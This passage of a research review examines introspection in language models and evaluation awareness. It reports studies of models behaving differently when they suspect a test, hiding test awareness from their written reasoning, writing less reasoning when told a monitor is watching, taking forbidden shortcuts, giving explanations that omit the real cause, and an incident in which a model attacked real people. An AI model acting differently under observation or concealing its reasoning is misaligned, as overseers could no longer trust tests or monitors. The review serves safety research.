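A bias toward "yes" doesn't help if the model has to identify which of several sentences contains the injection. Hahami and colleagues tested this with five sentences, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. At the best layer and strength, the 3-billion-parameter Llama was right about 65% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter one about 88%. With ten sentences, averaged over all the layers and strengths they tried, the larger model was right only 16.8% of the time, so the ability appears in some settings and not others.

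A model can learn this skill through training. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama on the ten-sentence task raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. The researchers also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, but average accuracy there was at most 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, combined the two questions. Their prompt listed ten numbered words. They injected a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model had to answer with a position or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not learn anything from its own words and nobody had to interpret a free response. These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

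| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

One experiment tested whether the concept's meaning was enough for the models to find its position, by replacing a word in the list with the concept word and injecting nothing. The models picked that position in at most 10.7% of trials, and using a random word instead of the concept word gave much the same result. Another experiment injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. The models found the right position in 0% to 6.7% of trials and reported a change no more often than when nothing had been changed.

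Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large disturbance. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best but did not search the random vectors in the same way. The text control is also a milder disturbance than the injections. It adds one ordinary word to a list of ordinary words, while the injected vectors, added within the first four layers, were three to six times as long as the activations there. A garbled or wildly unsuitable word would be a closer match, because the model could plausibly confuse that anomaly in the input with an injection.

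### A default answer of "no"

Both mechanism studies found parts of the network that suppress reports by default. In Gemma-3-27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identifies "gate" features in later layers that push the model to answer "no". These features are most active when no vector is injected, and their activity falls as an injected vector gets stronger in either direction. Restoring their normal values during injected runs cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their values from injected runs during normal runs made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. When the model was forced to name a concept, restoring the gates' normal values lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detection and naming depend on largely different parts of the network.

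Hundreds of thousands of weaker features switch the gates off. Some are specific to a concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in text. No small group of them has much effect by itself.

The ability to tell whether there was an injection develops late in training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Assistant training may also suppress honest reports. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

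In the localisation task, Zou and colleagues found the same division among attention heads. They selected 32 "gate" heads that affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads that affect which position it names. Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs raised the share of "none" answers after an injection from 24–38% to 61–82%, depending on the model. When they took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in about 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%.

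They argue that this bears on Lindsey's fourth requirement. With the gates restored, supplying the router heads' information about the position usually doesn't produce a report, so the answer can't be a direct translation of the disturbance into a label. The inference is fair, but a smoke alarm with a separate display for the room number would have the same structure. The experiments show that the altered activations cause the report through several steps, but not that any of those steps represents the network's own state as such.

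### Explaining a decision already made

People ask models to explain their answers far more often than they ask about injected thoughts. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested such explanations by planting a known cause. Each multiple-choice question began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked afterwards why they had chosen X, three of the study's four models cited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

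Here the network writes its explanation after the answer, whereas the hint tests examine chains of thought. The explanation's omission of the cue still has two possible causes. The network may have generated a plausible explanation from the answer alone, or it may have used its record of the cue while writing without mentioning it.

To tell these apart, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named, and intervened on them during the explanation. In the most promising case, the direction recovered the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it changed the explanation's next-token probabilities clearly more than intervening on a comparable random direction did. But a direction learned in the same way from scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from the fitting procedure rather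 than from which option the expert had named.

The fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, although the two interventions changed its activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these experiments have not established that explanations draw on the real cause, but explicitly leaves open the possibility that they do. The cue's identity could still act through another direction or component.

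### What would count as monitoring

Any network that steering affects is sensitive to altered activations. For several models, the injection experiments support the stronger claim that altered activations cause the model to report an alteration. The evidence includes the low rates of false alarms, the localisation results and the experiments on gates, but the claim holds only for the right kind of injection and a favourable prompt. It is less clear whether these models monitor their own states, because a default answer of "no" that many kinds of disturbance can switch off would explain most of the results without any monitoring.

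Recording the gates during prompt-only trials would be informative. If strange text leaves them on, while injections that change the activations by a similar amount turn them off, then the model's report depends on something more specific than unusual activity. If both turn them off, the model is probably responding to unusual activity in general.

Singh and colleagues suggest further signs of a real monitor. A feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various kinds of abnormality, but not to a mere side effect, such as unusually long activation vectors when nobody has intervened. The models' failure to report the random vectors counts against a crude anomaly detector, but equally against a general monitor, which should detect a large random disturbance in the model's processing.

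The rest of the network should also use the feature, for example to hedge an answer or check it again, without anyone asking about injections. One of Lindsey's experiments comes close to this. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The text was the same both times, so Claude's judgement about its own output depended on its earlier activations. But the injection may simply have made the word seem less out of place. Mentioning bread earlier in the conversation, with no injection, would test that explanation. If Claude still called the word an accident, its judgement would depend on more than whether bread had come up.

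## Claims that a model knows it is being tested

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in use, but the prediction can be wrong if the model acts differently when a task looks like a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, calls the ability to tell tests from real use and adapt to the difference *evaluation awareness*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

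A model might recognise every test without changing its behaviour. Unlike an injected thought, a test leaves clues in the prompt, so editing the input can show whether the model responds to those clues, but not whether it represents the fact that it is being tested.

### Reports from late 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. One result, reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), was that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

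A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is. All of these runs were tests, so they do not show how often the model raises the question in ordinary work. If it also did so in 96% of that work, raising the question would not be evidence that it can detect tests.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two earlier models. When AISI asked after the task, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But the question is itself an input edit, and it could prompt a judgement that the model had not made while working.

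*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of Anthropic's automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The readouts alone can't provide this estimate, because a representation can accompany a choice without affecting it.

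### Making a prompt look more like a test

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing style alone can lead models to answer that they are being evaluated. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, with one paragraph in each pair in the style of an AI researcher, including technical terms and citations, and the other in the style of an ordinary user. They attached these paragraphs to programming questions and asked several models whether they were in an evaluation. The researcher style raised the share of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points. Even when the system prompt stated that the model was talking to real users, the share was between 15% and 55%.

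The answers clearly change when the text resembles researchers' writing. But researchers also use chatbots for ordinary work, so the style is weak evidence of a test. Style may not be the only difference, either, because one of the paper's two sample paragraphs is about cryptographic keys and the other is about reactions to a product launch.

The cues seem to change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six fairly small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were about artificial-looking details or the format, such as multiple-choice answers. In models with around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while about 35% of the reasons were about a remembered benchmark or the apparent purpose of the question.

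Models' explanations often leave out what influenced their outputs, so Singh and Chaudhary also used integrated gradients. This method estimates each token's contribution by tracking how the output changes as a blank input is gradually turned into the real one. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal for "evaluation", compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. The wider spread fits the idea that the larger model uses more context. However, the intermediate inputs are blends of the blank and real inputs that don't correspond to any text, so an input edit that removes the supposed cues would be a useful check on these results.

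In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them, whereas the experiments above measured how models classify a prompt. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one task.

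The line also tells the model that someone will look at its behaviour, so its effect could come from the mention of a test or of scrutiny. Two other lines could separate these. The first would say that a customer will review the agent's conduct, which mentions scrutiny but no test. The second would mention a benchmark of computing speed, which is a test that doesn't involve scrutiny of conduct. If only the first reduced shortcuts, the model would be responding to scrutiny, which it can also face in real use. 凤凰网 reports a related result from OpenAI, whose agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

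### Steering toward "evaluation"

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a mean-difference direction for each layer from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggested real use ("You are talking to a real user") and the other suggested a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator").

In six models, this direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. Its correlation with those mentions never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the models the correlation was lower than for random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, so there was little variation to predict.

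They then steered four models toward the evaluation end of the direction, and another model scored the answers from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). The average score rose by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and gave empty answers at many settings. At full strength, the added vector was as long as a typical activation vector in that layer, which is a very large disturbance.

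So the direction can influence what some models say about being tested, but the weak correlation gives no reason to think it normally does. All the steered prompts came from a benchmark, so a model that said it was being tested was always right. Steering the models in ordinary conversations would show whether the vector helps them recognize tests or just makes them talk about tests.

The checkpoints of the Olmo models also allow a simpler interpretation. The models already had a direction separating tests from conversations before they were trained as assistants, when they had learned only to continue text. Its cosine similarity to the later directions was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. Before assistant training, the direction may have reflected how texts about evaluators differ from texts about users, and the training could have built on this difference.

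### A model trained to leave a mark

To test any of these methods properly, researchers need to know when a model has recognised that it is being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this known by building a *model organism*, a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models, called X100, that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep adding the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

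They then told the model that it was an X100 and either added a sentence about its situation or steered it. The steering vector came from the same kind of contrast that Heidari and colleagues used. These are the percentages of answers with the symbol on four of the 14 sets of prompts:

| Condition | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real conversations (WildChat) |
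|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.7 | 63.2 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Told "evaluation" | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Steered toward evaluation | 99.9 | 62.6 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Told "not an evaluation" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Told "deployment" | 98.3 | 61.0 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Steered toward deployment | 90.6 | 37.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that prompts work better than vectors, which holds for the sentences that say whether the situation is an evaluation. But on all 14 sets, the vector toward deployment reduced the symbol more than the "deployment" sentence did. They suggest that the sentence is weak because a model can be deployed and tested at the same time.

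The comparison also depends on the strength of the vector. The researchers chose a strength that preserved the model's performance, about a tenth of the activations' usual length at each of six layers. A stronger vector might have changed the symbol more but damaged the answers.

The training documents state a rule about evaluations, and a sentence saying "this is an evaluation" also supplies the rule's condition directly, so the model can follow the rule without recognising anything. The unchanged prompts are a better test of recognition, and on those the symbol appears mostly when the prompt looks like an exam question. It appeared in nearly all answers to knowledge questions but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, which is also a test. Across all the prompts, the symbol was associated with the original model's remarks about test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not with its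 remarks about the user's intent to test it (−0.09). In the reasoning puzzles, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

The symbol therefore labels test-like text more than a belief about the situation. It is still useful for checking methods that read activations, none of which predicted it reliably. The steering vector was the most effective of the vectors at changing the symbol without harming performance, but its median AUROC just before the model began its reasoning was 0.485 over four sets of prompts, about the same as guessing. This shows that a direction can be effective at producing a behaviour without helping to predict when the behaviour occurs on its own.

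### Why an effect does not fix a meaning

Baek and colleagues compared two explanations for why models behave better when they think someone is watching: *scheming*, in which a model hides its goals to protect them, and *sycophancy*, in which it gives researchers what they seem to want. They used a sparse autoencoder for GPT-OSS-20b to pick out features that responded to prompts about ratings, audiences and expectations (sycophancy) or about getting caught, protecting goals and avoiding retraining (scheming). Steering with either kind of feature raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount.

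Unrelated vectors can have the same effect on a score for awareness. Suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit added to either of two activations. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) then raises it by 1, although the two vectors have nothing in common. In a layer with thousands of activations, countless vectors change the score by the same amount. The experiment measures only the score, so it can't determine what else a vector represents. The features for ratings and those for getting caught may also share something relevant, since both involve an observer.

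The scoring method could also make a vector that merely encourages type hints look like one that increases awareness. Type hints are notes in program code about the kind of data a function uses, and the researchers told the model to include them only if it suspected an evaluation. They then calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that were in the researcher style with the share of researcher-style prompts that the model flagged. With 50 prompts in each style, a model that flags 20 researcher-style prompts and no others scores 0.57, while one that adds type hints to everything scores 0.67. Reporting how often the model added type hints for each style separately would settle this.

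The minimum control is a set of random vectors of the same length as the one being tested, which show how much any disturbance of that size changes the score. This control is weak because a random vector seldom resembles anything the network uses. Vectors built in the same way from unrelated contrasts, such as "You are talking to a nurse" and "You are talking to a teacher", are a stricter control.

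Matched text edits can help identify what a direction responds to. The prompt "I evaluate AI models for a living. What should I cook tonight?" mentions evaluation but is an ordinary request. If it moves activations toward "evaluation", the direction probably tracks the topic. A pupil's multiple-choice homework is real use but has the format of a test. If it also moves activations toward "evaluation", the direction probably tracks the format.

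Researchers also need to check for general damage, because a damaged model may produce odd statements about its situation. Baek and colleagues excluded settings at which more than 10% of the code was invalid, and Heidari and colleagues excluded empty answers. Measuring accuracy on unrelated questions would catch milder damage.

### Does a belief guide the behaviour?

A model's statement that it is being tested may not explain its behaviour, even if the statement looks sincere. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with AISI's test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm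 real people. A belief that nobody real was involved therefore can't explain all the attacks, unless the model's answers were wrong about its own beliefs.

Other evidence on behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about tests in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such changes had little or no effect on answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes steering the model against test awareness and related concepts. The steering made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This could mean that a belief about being tested restrains only some kinds of behaviour. The steering might also have weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which would produce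 the same result without any such belief.

An experiment that combines a text edit with a patch could separate these explanations. Researchers with access to Fable 5.2's activations could add peralice's line about a benchmark, then set the supposed test direction to its value from the run without the line. If shortcuts became common again, and patching other directions had no such effect, the line probably affects the model through that direction. The case that the model believes it is being tested would be stronger if the same patch also blocked the effects of very different clues, such as an exam format or an obviously fictional company, on several kinds of behaviour.
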